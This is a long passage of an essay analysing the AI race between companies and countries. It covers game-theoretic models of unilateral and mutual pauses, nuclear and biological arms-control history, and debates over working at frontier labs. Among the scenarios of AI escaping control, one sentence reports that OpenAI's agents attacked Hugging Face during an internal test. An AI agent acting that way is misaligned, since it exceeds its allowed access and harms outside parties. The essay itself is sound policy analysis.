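With a 5 per cent chance of disaster, advancing alone is the best outcome and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With a 20 per cent chance, it is worse than mutual restraint and the game is a stag hunt. The change comes when the chance of disaster exceeds

1 / (1 + *d*)

where *d* is how many times as bad a disaster is as victory is good. If *d* is 9, the threshold is 10 per cent. If *d* is 99, it is 1 per cent. Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance at 10 per cent or more, so by their own estimates mutual restraint may be possible.

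Hunter Ash, who describes himself as about as far from an AI safety advocate as possible, disagrees. In a passage the post quotes, he argues that nuclear deterrence works because a country can build nuclear weapons without using them. On the safety advocates' own view, he says, building a superhuman AI and "firing" it are the same action. A country that kept its promise not to build one would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly did. He concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is "well north of 50%".

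The formula gives 50 per cent only if a disaster is no worse than victory is good, which few people would accept about human extinction. The harm of losing doesn't appear in the threshold, but it does affect how much trust a country needs. In the 20 per cent column, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 44 per cent likely to do the same. If defeat were five times as bad as victory is good, that figure would rise to 71 per cent. Ash's fear of losing can easily stop two suspicious countries from cooperating, even though it doesn't turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

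Readers of the post also objected to its assumption that disaster is much worse than victory is good. A leader who expects superhuman AI to cure ageing might think victory would let them live indefinitely instead of dying. But if a losing country's AI could also escape control, the case for restraint is stronger than the post suggests. If disaster were likely enough, each country would hold back regardless of what its rival did.

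In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that one of two countries, but not both, will certainly build artificial general intelligence, and that each can only choose whether to hurry. They find that countries tend to hurry when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the risks look larger than the advantage, countries may still hurry, but cooperation becomes more stable. In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that adding cumulative dangers to a race could create conditions for cooperation.

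The disagreement is mostly about what governments believe. Trump's slogan treats advancing alone as the best outcome, and Beijing has dismissed a slowdown as fearmongering. Neither government sounds willing to hold back if the other does, although one that would accept a deal has reason to look as if it doesn't need one.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumption behind the case for racing should lead its supporters to prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. The assumption is that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would let its owner defeat any army. If so, a rival might bomb the data centres before the project was finished, an AI that escaped control would be as dangerous as a conquering state, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman give mutual restraint a value of 10, advancing alone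 2, a race 1 and holding back alone 0. A country should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the chance would have to be more than one in two.

They also describe how a sensible government could still choose to build. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, it will build. The decision depends on how likely China is to build, and a pause might change that likelihood. Conversely, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes rivals more likely to race.

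### Two firms and a shared danger

These games let each side choose only once, but real companies can watch each other and change speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, started from Amodei's September essay and asked when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

In their model, each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (flat out), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. Its profit rises with its own capability and falls as its rival's grows, but if both advance equally, both gain. Safety, which includes technical research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the leading firm's capability doesn't exceed the level of safety. Once it does, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk either stays constant or grows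 with the gap. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Even if the firms pause, the risk lasts until safety catches up with the existing AI model.

Suppose a firm's own full-speed work raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's full-speed work lowers it at a rate β. A firm that races instead of keeping pace with safety moves faster by 1 − *g*. If both race, each firm's profit therefore grows faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If only one of them slows down while the other keeps racing, the one that slows gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α. These two figures divide the possible levels of risk into three regions:

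- If the risk is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and two level firms can't keep to the pace of safety forever.
- If it is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both possible.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

When the risk grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant risk that would make racing equally valuable. The table's example assumes constant risk, with α at 40 per cent a year, β at 20 per cent, *g* at 0.5 and firms that discount future profits by 25 per cent a year. These values give cutoffs of 10 and 20 per cent a year.

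| Yearly rate of disaster beyond the safe level | Value of both pacing, in years of present profit | Value of both racing | What the firms can settle on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 10.0 | racing |
| 15% | 6.7 | 5.0 | racing or pacing |
| 25% | 6.7 | 3.3 | pacing |

At 15 per cent, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this region with a firm that has a small lead and is exactly at the safe level. If it races, it can expect 0.345 per unit of its initial profit. If it slows until its rival catches up and the rival then races on, it gets 0.340. If the rival joins it in pacing, the same formulas give 0.370. A failed attempt at pacing therefore lowers the leader's expected payoff by 1.5 per cent, and the attempt is worth making if the leader sees more than about a 17 per cent chance that the rival will join in. An offer to pause if others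 follow could also make a difference here.

In both cases the rival races until it catches up, so its racing isn't a sign of bad faith. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if the follower slowed down, the leader would be less willing to wait for it. An American government that paused and saw China still catching up could easily mistake this for bad faith.

When the risk is above the upper cutoff, a leader gains from a brief pause even if its rival never slows. If the yearly risk of disaster is 25 per cent, a leader at the safe level avoids that risk by giving up 20 percentage points of yearly profit growth. The pause is therefore in the leader's selfish interest, which contradicts the claim that a firm never gains from unilateral restraint. This applies only to a leader, because the danger depends only on the more capable firm, and the pause no longer reduces the risk once the rival has caught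 up.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 5 and 10 per cent, and a danger of 15 per cent would move from the middle region to the top one. Stafford and colleagues found that safety research can tempt rivals to deploy sooner, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model it mainly reduces what a firm gains by getting ahead of safety research. Patience also makes pacing easier if the danger grows with distance, because the worst of it comes later in the race.

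Two firms in the middle region could also miss their chance to pace by starting too late. If capability is already far beyond the safe level, waiting for safety to catch up means a long period of lost growth and continued danger, so a leader would rather race on and keep its lead.

### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

Firms that can see each other's progress can deter cheating by threatening to race if the other does. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm sees only its rival's released models, which appear after a fixed delay. A firm that cheats can race unnoticed during the delay. By the time its rival responds, the cheating firm has a lead that the rival can't close, and it earns higher profits until a disaster strikes.

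A longer delay makes cheating more attractive. In the example above, with a 15 per cent yearly rate of disaster, the firms can keep pacing if the delay is at most about four years. At 11 per cent, just above the lower cutoff, the limit is about eight months. Below the lower cutoff, the firms can't keep pacing however short the delay is. Above the upper cutoff, even a long delay doesn't matter, because neither firm wants to race ahead.

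American companies already keep their best models private for months, so the shorter limit is the worrying one. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside each company could report on unreleased models, which is close to the first step Amodei proposed in September. Holding models back for longer would leave Chinese labs less to copy but would also give China more reason to suspect a hidden breakthrough.

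In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, ignorance was safest because each team chose its level of safety only once, so teams could not use what they learned to punish a team that cheated, as Fudenberg and Koh's firms can.

Several of Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions favour restraint. Both firms know exactly where the safe level is, which no real company does. An optimistic company and a worried one would disagree about which region they were in. In the version with a delay, unreleased models also pose no danger, although OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. But the firms count only their own lost profits, which makes restraint look less attractive than it would to a government that cared about its citizens. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

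### When a state would choose a moratorium

The philosopher Edward Roussel and colleagues study states directly in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. A leading state and a lagging one each choose to race towards superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of disaster if they win, or to pause, which makes victory slower but safe. Their choices depend on four variables:

- the capability gap between them
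- the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing costs nothing) to 1 (winner takes all)
- the cost of losing control of the AI, compared with the value of a safe victory
- the uncertainty of the race, which in the formulas works like luck and gives the laggard a better chance

Racing shifts the gap between the states by 0.15 in the racer's favour. In a winner-take-all race with little uncertainty, if two states are level and only one races, it wins 82 per cent of the time. A leader that is 0.2 ahead still wins 62 per cent of the time if it pauses while the laggard races. The table, calculated from the formulas, shows how great the harm from losing control must be before states pause.

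| Situation | Both race if the cost is below | In between | Both pause if the cost is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level states, winner takes all, little uncertainty (0.1) | 1.6 | both race or both pause | 8.9 |
| The same, with a winner's advantage of 0.7 | 0.8 | both race or both pause | 5.9 |
| The same as the first row, with more uncertainty (0.2) | 0.8 | both race or both pause | 2.2 |
| The same as the first row, with a gap of 0.2 | 1.4 | the leader pauses and the laggard races | 3.6 |

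When states are equally advanced, the result resembles Fudenberg and Koh's three regions. When one is ahead, a new case arises that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. The leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and has the most to lose from a disaster, while the laggard races because this is its only chance to overtake. If the United States is the leader in such a case, its pause could be rational even though China would not pause in return. China would have raced even if the United States had too, so the American pause would not be the cause of China's racing.

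The moratorium in the model is also less demanding than the word suggests, because when both states pause, one still wins the full prize safely. A ban on superintelligence would give neither state the prize, so the table applies more to racing carefully together than to giving up the technology. The 15 per cent risk comes from surveys of researchers. If racing carried only a 5 per cent risk, two evenly matched states in the first row would race until the cost reached 2.9.

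Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium may be closer than people assume, because governments increasingly worry about losing control. Their evidence includes opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and President Joe Biden's executive order on AI from the same year, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, but readers can check its formulas and put in other numbers if they find the conclusion too optimistic.

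### What a mutual pause needs

Countries in a prisoner's dilemma can still pause together if each can catch the other cheating in time. In Gan's agreement game, inspectors discover a secret advance at an average rate of *m* times a month, and must do so within a response window of *w* months, which depends on the catch-up time. A cheat escapes with probability exp(−*mw*), so deterring it requires *m* to be at least ξ/*w*, where ξ is the logarithm of the ratio of a country's gain from cheating to its gain from cooperating, both compared with an open race. The pause can hold only if this much monitoring costs each country no more than it gains by cooperating. In Gan's example, cheating gains 2.2 and cooperating 1.5, so ξ is 0.38. With a 12-month window, the countries need 0.032 discoveries a month, which gives only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time, and they are willing to pay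 for up to 0.056. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, a cheat could catch up faster every month, and the necessary monitoring becomes too expensive after about 19 months. At half the cost per inspection, the agreement could last almost 32 months.

Gan considers only the financial cost of monitoring. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors also learn military secrets. Ordinary AI would be hard to inspect because hospitals and armies use the same systems. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easier to inspect because it would need very large data centres that a country could keep separate from its military ones. That would no longer be true if companies learned to train such systems across many small sites.

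### Biological weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work on them to defence. He extended the decision to toxins a few months later, and by 1973 the United States had destroyed its stocks. He didn't wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers considered germ weapons slow and unpredictable, and a country with nuclear weapons had little need of them. They were also cheap, so the United States had an interest in discouraging poorer countries from acquiring them. It preferred to hold back whatever Moscow did, so its ranking of the possible outcomes was close to harmony.

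At first Moscow seemed to follow. It had insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons, but it accepted a separate one on biological weapons in 1971 and signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Soon afterwards it secretly enlarged its programme. It set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that worked on germ weapons and employed tens of thousands of people, according to its former deputy head, Ken Alibek. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected in 1989.

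American restraint probably didn't cause most of the expansion in the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union had worked on these weapons since the 1920s. Much of the pressure to expand came from scientists, including the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who told the leadership that genetic engineering would transform weapons and that the country was behind the West. That argument would have been at least as strong if the Americans had kept their own programme.

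Some evidence points the other way. The American exit gave Moscow a chance to get far ahead in a whole class of weapons, a lead that was less attractive to pursue while the United States could match it. Many Soviet officials also didn't believe that the Americans had stopped. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued that American intelligence added to their doubts by feeding Moscow false reports of a continuing secret programme. If he was right, the Soviet Union was partly responding to restraint that it thought was fake. The convention had no inspections that could have corrected the mistake or caught the Soviet cheating.

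Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons did little military harm to the United States, which kept its nuclear weapons and had never relied on germs. It did leave the country facing a large Soviet arsenal that it underestimated and had poor defences against, and in the 1990s the United States spent money on dismantling former Soviet plants and finding other work for their scientists. The victims at Sverdlovsk suffered most from the Soviet expansion. Nixon's decision is weak support for giving up AI, however, because few American officials think AI has as little military value as anthrax.

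### Plutonium after 1977

Reprocessing used fuel from nuclear reactors separates out plutonium, which can fuel other reactors or go into bombs. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. President Gerald Ford later said that reprocessing should wait until the world could control the danger. On 7 April 1977, his successor, Jimmy Carter, indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States, partly to set an example.

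France, Britain and Japan went ahead with reprocessing spent nuclear fuel. France expanded its plant at La Hague with money from foreign customers. Britain approved a large new plant, Thorp, in 1978 after a public inquiry. Japan started a smaller one at Tokai in 1977 after persuading Carter's government, which had a say over fuel from America, to allow it. Carter had said he wasn't trying to impose his will on countries that already had such plants.

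All three wanted plutonium before Carter acted because they had less oil, coal or uranium of their own than the United States and hoped plutonium would give them some energy independence. They preferred going ahead even to mutual restraint, so neither an American example nor an American plutonium industry would have stopped them.

Japanese, German and Swiss power companies sent used fuel to France and Britain, and a working American plant might have won some of those contracts. But the American industry was already in trouble. A plant in West Valley, New York, had stopped in 1972, and General Electric had given up on another in Illinois in 1974 without running it commercially. So the leakage rate was probably low, although nobody knows how many customers a third plant, in Barnwell, South Carolina, would have attracted.

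American policy had more effect on countries that didn't yet have reprocessing plants. South Korea dropped its plan to buy one from France in 1976, and France backed out of supplying Pakistan in 1978. Both decisions owed more to direct American pressure than to Carter's example, and South Korea's came before he set it. Still, the United States would have had a harder time pressing others to give up reprocessing while building a plant at home. Pakistan turned to enriching uranium instead and got its bomb that way.

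Barnwell's owners lost their investment, and the United States gave up a share of a new industry, but that industry has mostly done poorly. Uranium stayed cheaper than people in the 1970s had expected, and when President Ronald Reagan lifted the restriction in 1981, no American company went back to commercial reprocessing. Britain closed Thorp in 2018 and has about 140 tonnes of separated civil plutonium that it now plans to dispose of. Japan's plant at Rokkasho was still unfinished 30 years after construction began. France has done better and makes roughly a tenth of its nuclear electricity from recycled fuel, though reprocessing has probably cost it more than buying fresh uranium would have.

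## Whether a careful actor should take part because a worse one would

Suppose a country or company works through these questions and finds that if it holds back, a more dangerous rival will do the same work and no rival will hold back in return. It seems to follow that the careful actor should do the work itself, but philosophers have disagreed about that step for more than fifty years, and people who worry about AI disagreed about it in the autumn of 2026.

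### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. Poor health limits the jobs he can take, and his wife has to go out to work although they have small children. An older chemist offers him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who will probably push the research faster.

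Williams built his example so that, in the accounting rule, *L* is 1, because somebody will fill the one post, and *k* is above 1, because the other man is keener. A utilitarian, who judges an act only by its results, will tell George to take the job, especially as his family needs the money. Williams thought this answer was, at the least, not obviously right, and that a theory that made it obvious had left something out.

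On the utilitarian view, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. George's opposition to these weapons counts as just one more preference in the total, and he has to set it aside because another man is enthusiastic about the work. Williams argued that a person's deepest commitments are what his life is about, and that demanding he drop them whenever other people's plans change the utilitarian total is an attack on his integrity.

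Williams thought integrity could sometimes be outweighed. In his companion example, Jim, a traveller in South America, finds a captain about to have twenty prisoners shot. If Jim shoots one of them, the captain will free the rest. If he refuses, a soldier will shoot all twenty. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot the one.

Someone who expects a careless company to kill everybody, and a careful one probably not to, will see AI as similar to Bernard Williams's example of Jim, who must shoot one prisoner or let all twenty be killed. But Jim knows what will happen if he accepts and if he refuses, and an AI company doesn't. The prisoners are also begging Jim to accept, whereas hardly anyone outside the AI companies has asked them to take the risk.

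George's case is also simpler than a company's. There is only one job, so George keeps the keen chemist out by taking it. When Anthropic trains a frontier model, xAI and Alibaba can still train theirs, and Anthropic holds them back only if it takes their customers, staff or chips. Even George might not keep his rival out of weapons work. Suppose George would do two units of dangerous research a year and the keen chemist three. If George accepts and the keen chemist has an even chance of finding another weapons post that would have stayed empty, the expected total is 3.5 units a year, compared with 3 if George refuses.

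### A share of the harm

In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover distinguished two versions of the general excuse. One is that a person's contribution is too small to matter, and the other is that the result will be the same because somebody else will act.

Glover answered the claim about small contributions with a story about a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each eat a different villager's lunch of a hundred beans. They feel guilty, so on the next raid each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No villager can notice what any one bandit took, but the villagers all go hungry as before. Glover concluded that even a tiny share of a harm counts.

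When a harm is very large, each contributor's share can be large too. Suppose an AI company raises the chance of a disaster that kills all eight billion people by a tenth of a percentage point. That is eight million expected deaths, or 4,000 for each of 2,000 employees who contribute equally. But if the company lowers the chance by as much, each employee saves 4,000 lives in expectation, so this arithmetic alone can't settle whether someone should work there.

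Glover took the second excuse, that somebody else will act, more seriously. He associated a strict rule of refusal with Alexander Solzhenitsyn's remark that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. He thought that anyone who follows such a rule whatever the results may care more about their own virtue than about other people. But he also thought that people who say "somebody else will" forget side effects. A refusal may encourage others to refuse, and an acceptance makes the next one easier. In the accounting rule, these effects belong in *R*.

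Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable for what the group does, however little difference their own part makes. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden, where almost no airman individually affected how much of the city burned. On this view, George would share responsibility for the laboratory's weapons even if he slowed their development.

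Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, applies something like this view to AI companies. In an interview with Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she called Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had recently joined Anthropic, a sellout, and said of him, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic."

### When every careful person reasons like George

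In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither gunman changed whether the man died, but together they killed him. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

The history of the American AI companies somewhat fits this pattern. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that people probably couldn't stop AI development, and that if it was going to happen anyway, somebody other than Google should do it first. The email later became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI that December. In 2021 Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, partly because they wanted to give safety more weight. Musk started xAI in 2023 and also presented it as a safer path.

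Each founder could argue that the existing companies would carry on without him. But by 2026 there were four companies in the race instead of one, and in Gan's model a race among four is more dangerous than one between two or three. The founders can answer that Google would have built powerful AI alone and with less scrutiny, and that newcomers published safety research and policies that others copied. Nobody can test what would have happened otherwise, but a founder who assumed that his company wouldn't attract more competitors was wrong.

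The people who reason this way could also act together. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, employees of the leading laboratories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of the whole frontier. They wanted society to have the option to buy time. Such a letter lets employees stay in their jobs without accepting that the race has to go on, though signing it is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning.

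### *Against SURA*

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he was leaving rather than contribute to the company's race with OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the work of making AI pursue what people want, publicly agreed about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. But he believed Anthropic was trying its best and didn't resign.

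Scott Alexander's essay *Against SURA*, from the same autumn, opposes the view that everybody in Coxon's position must do what he did. SURA is Alexander's abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He attributes three demands to its supporters:

- Companies that take alignment seriously must stop, whether or not the race continues without them.
- Their employees must quit, even if they work on safety and think their company better than its competitors.
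- A country that takes alignment seriously must ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whatever China does.

Alexander wants a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but doubts that it will happen. He thinks many of the good outcomes would come from a fallback, Plan C, in which careful companies build a lead and use it to work on safety. They would release their AI "at the last possible moment" before less careful companies beat them to it. Plan A needs public alarm, informed politicians and ways of checking that others have stopped. Alexander fears that SURA would leave companies without the staff who care about alignment, whom Plan C needs. He had argued years earlier that a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most damage to the companies that could be shamed.

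The worry is older than his essay. According to a statement quoted in the forum discussion *ai pause will likely backfire*, a halt by one company or country "differentially advantages the least responsible actors".

Whether Alexander is right depends heavily on how well the fallback would work. Suppose a global pause would end well 95 per cent of the time, and has a 10 per cent chance of happening if careful people campaign for it while staying in the industry. Suppose also that their leaving would lower the fallback's chance of success by ten percentage points. They should then leave only if doing so would make the pause much more likely.

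| Chance that the fallback ends well if they stay | Chance if they leave | How likely the pause must become for leaving to be worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 75% | 65% | 40% |
| 20% | 10% | 21% |

Alexander is near the top of the table. In an exchange with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, he gave a really good version of the fallback a better than 90 per cent chance of working. Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Alexander explained that he puts the overall chance of doom at 25 per cent and expects a really good fallback to cut that by a little more than half. So his 90 per cent comes from general optimism about alignment rather than an estimate of what researchers could finish in six to twelve months.

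The length of the lead matters too. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the less careful competitor is another American company, a careful one can slow down for only a few months before losing its lead. It has longer only if its American competitors slow down with it, or if it considers them careful.

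### What one departure changes

Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a global pause probably won't happen and that much of the hope lies in the fallback. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks Alexander compares everybody stopping with nobody stopping, when an employee decides only for himself. He thinks the fallback would suffer if every careful person left at once, but he expects that a few people leaving and explaining why would help bring about a pause, and perhaps even help the fallback.

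Whether resigning does good probably depends on the employee's job. If a researcher who makes models more capable resigns, the company loses a little time finding a replacement, but hiring one doesn't undo the public warning. If a safety researcher resigns, the company may become more dangerous, so the warning has to do more good to justify leaving. Alexander defined SURA to cover both kinds of employee, which makes it easier to criticize. Its supporters could drop the demand that safety researchers quit and keep most of their argument.

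Mowshowitz also thinks that building something that might kill everyone looks plainly evil to a deontologist, someone who believes certain acts are wrong whatever their results. He isn't a deontologist, and he accepts that a person might have good reason to build it anyway, as long as they don't pretend that doing so is innocent. He rejects outright the excuse that somebody else would build it.

Alexander compared working at an AI laboratory with paying to use its models, since customers also finance the race. Mowshowitz thinks the comparison is confused. On Glover's view, each customer shares in the harm, but with hundreds of millions of customers, that share is a tiny fraction of an engineer's. Alexander's comparison is effective against someone who thinks any contribution is forbidden, but not against someone who considers how large each contribution is.

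### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks Alexander attacked a version of the unilateral pause that few people should defend. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposes that one leading company announce that it has stopped training frontier models, and perhaps smaller-scale capabilities research too. The company would move the staff to alignment and products, and would start training again if its pause did not lead others to pause.

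The company would define the pause for itself. Irving thinks this is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors, because the company can name the teams and projects that stop. It could later adapt the definition with other companies and governments.

The company would keep selling its existing models, as the pause supporter in Astral Codex Ten's mock dialogue also suggests, so the leakage rate for present uses would be low. Moving staff to alignment would let the company learn something even if nobody followed.

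The longer a company pauses, the more of its lead it loses. A company three months ahead of its nearest American rival would lose about half its lead in a six-week pause if the rival got nothing from its work. This loss has to be weighed against the chance that the rival joins the pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's example of two profit-seeking firms, a chance of about 17 per cent was enough to justify pausing.

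A company could instead promise to pause if its competitors do. Irving denies that this promise is simply easier to obtain, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors were doing and why, which companies rarely do. This is a good objection, but it also applies to his own plan, in which the company must judge whether others are following before it decides whether to resume. Its managers will have an interest in concluding that others aren't, and after a few weeks the evidence may support almost any answer. The company could reduce this problem by announcing in advance when it will decide and what signs it will look for.

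Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks resembles part of Irving's plan. RogerDearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. But Amodei said Anthropic delayed training to improve its security and alignment, and he didn't make the delay's length depend on competitors' actions, so it was a poor test of whether others would follow. Lifland's plan for the United States is closer to Irving's plan for a company, since both begin by stopping and resume only if stopping fails.

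### A plan for every side

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Alexander's fallback itself. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he summarises it as a plan in which the careful companies race to widen their lead, pause among themselves when AI is about to become dangerous, put all their effort into making one AI safe, and then release it just before the others catch up.

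Buterin says this makes perfect sense to the people pursuing it, but he thinks it amounts to the same plan as the cruder American ambition to win and dominate. In both, people who see themselves as the good side accelerate to act before the bad side does.

He tests the plan with a version of the golden rule, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He borrows Alexander's own distinction between symmetric weapons such as violence, which work equally well for good and bad people, and asymmetric ones such as logical debate, which help whoever is right. Racing for a lead is symmetric, because it works just as well for a Chinese company that sincerely thinks itself the careful one. If both sides adopt the plan, each accelerates to stay ahead of the other, and neither gets the lead it meant to use for safety.

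Alexander can answer that he prefers a global pause, and that his fallback is for a world where the others are already racing. That doesn't entirely meet the objection, because a company has to start building its lead long before it knows whether a pause will fail, and its rivals can see it doing so. He could also say that the sides aren't alike, since one is more careful. That answer would be much stronger with outside evidence of how careful each side is. Every side could adopt a rule that the developer rated safest by independent testers should lead, though each would probably dispute the testers' choice.

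Buterin sympathises with Chinese and other labs that publish their models' weights, and he says he has only medium confidence in his views. A reader who fears misuse of open models more than Buterin does may accept the golden rule and still want American companies to stay ahead.

### Spending a lead or dropping out

Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whom Elmore criticised, works at Anthropic but says he writes only for himself. His series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* distinguishes two ways for one actor to hold back. It can burn a lead, which means slowing down without falling behind, or drop out, which means slowing down even though others will overtake it.

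An actor's reasons for dropping out of the race don't all depend on results. It may think the risk of continuing is too high, or hope to ease the pressure on others a little. It may also refuse to be the one that destroys humanity even if somebody else will, or want to follow the policy it hopes everyone in its position would follow. An actor that drops out can still do safety research and give it away, which would lower the danger from those still racing.

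Carlsmith gives an example in which two countries could race to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if the first country builds it, 60 per cent if the second does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If either country builds it and humanity survives, that country dominates the world. Carlsmith thinks such a race can be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma.

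The example can show how much confidence in the rival is enough. In the table, the first country values a world it dominates at 1 and extinction at 0. We assume that it would certainly win if it rushed, and that mutual restraint leads to a world halfway between the two kinds of domination.

| Value to the first country of a world its rival dominates | Chance of the rival's restraint that makes holding back worthwhile |
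|---|---|
| 1 (no worse than its own victory) | 20% |
| 0.5 | 63% |
| 0 (as bad as extinction) | holding back is never worthwhile |

In this example *k* is only 1.2, so fear of the rival's victory matters far more than the difference in safety. Carlsmith worries that restraint could give authoritarian governments an advantage. But he also thinks people who admit the danger and still rule out restraint are planning to die in any scenario where survival requires restraint. He wants governments to build the ability to slow AI down before they need it, and he disagrees with advocates who would give up on technical safety work.

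In her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace argued that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down because they imagined only extreme measures, like a worldwide ban enforced by violence. She listed milder ones, such as declining to spend a career advancing AI, persuading funders and chip makers to hold back, and organising researchers who think their own work could kill everyone. She also pointed out that societies have held back from valuable technologies before, including some kinds of genetic engineering and some medical trials.

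Grace's examples of restraint, such as human cloning, are evidence against the assumption that somebody will always step in. Relatively few people can do the most advanced AI research, and those who understand the danger have a selfish reason not to replace someone who abstains. But no company could expect to make hundreds of billions of dollars from cloning people, and no government could expect military supremacy from it, so her examples probably make restraint look easier than it would be for frontier AI.

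### The numbers behind each position

Few of these people state a leakage rate or a relative risk, but their arguments imply something about both.

| Position | *L* and *k* | *R* | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's fallback | *L* high and *k* well above 1 if careful companies stop | positive if careful people leave | long enough to make one AI safe |
| Mowshowitz | *L* high for one employee's work but zero for his warning | negative if departures cause alarm | less important for one person's choice |
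| Irving's pause | *L* low, since existing products stay on sale | unknown, and the pause is meant to reveal it | long enough for a short pause |
| Buterin | neither side can simply assume that *k* is above 1 | negative if neither side seeks dominance | nobody keeps one if everyone races for it |
| Carlsmith on dropping out | *k* is 1.2 in his example, and *L* may be below 1 | negative if others feel less pressure or use its safety research | given up |
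| Grace | *L* well below 1 | negative as others also refuse | less important |
| Elmore | any | any | any |

Amodei's reasons for staying in the race depend on different parts of this table. His "race to the top" requires a negative *R* but no lead, and according to thezvi, he admits that a company can pursue it from second place. Slowing down for safety without falling behind requires a lead. So if Anthropic takes part mainly for influence, it could let OpenAI pass it and still have that influence.

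Anthropic doesn't always talk as if that were so. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin includes the company's comment, after the White House accord, that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered him with a list of costly decisions, including delaying Mythos, refusing the Pentagon's terms and not selling to companies based in China. These decisions show that Anthropic will give up money for safety, but not that it would give up first place.

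The figures for China affect only some of these positions. If ChinaTalk is right that the United States could slow down on its own and probably keep its lead, Alexander's fallback becomes easier for American companies acting together. Buterin's and Elmore's objections would be unaffected.

### Objections that no number settles

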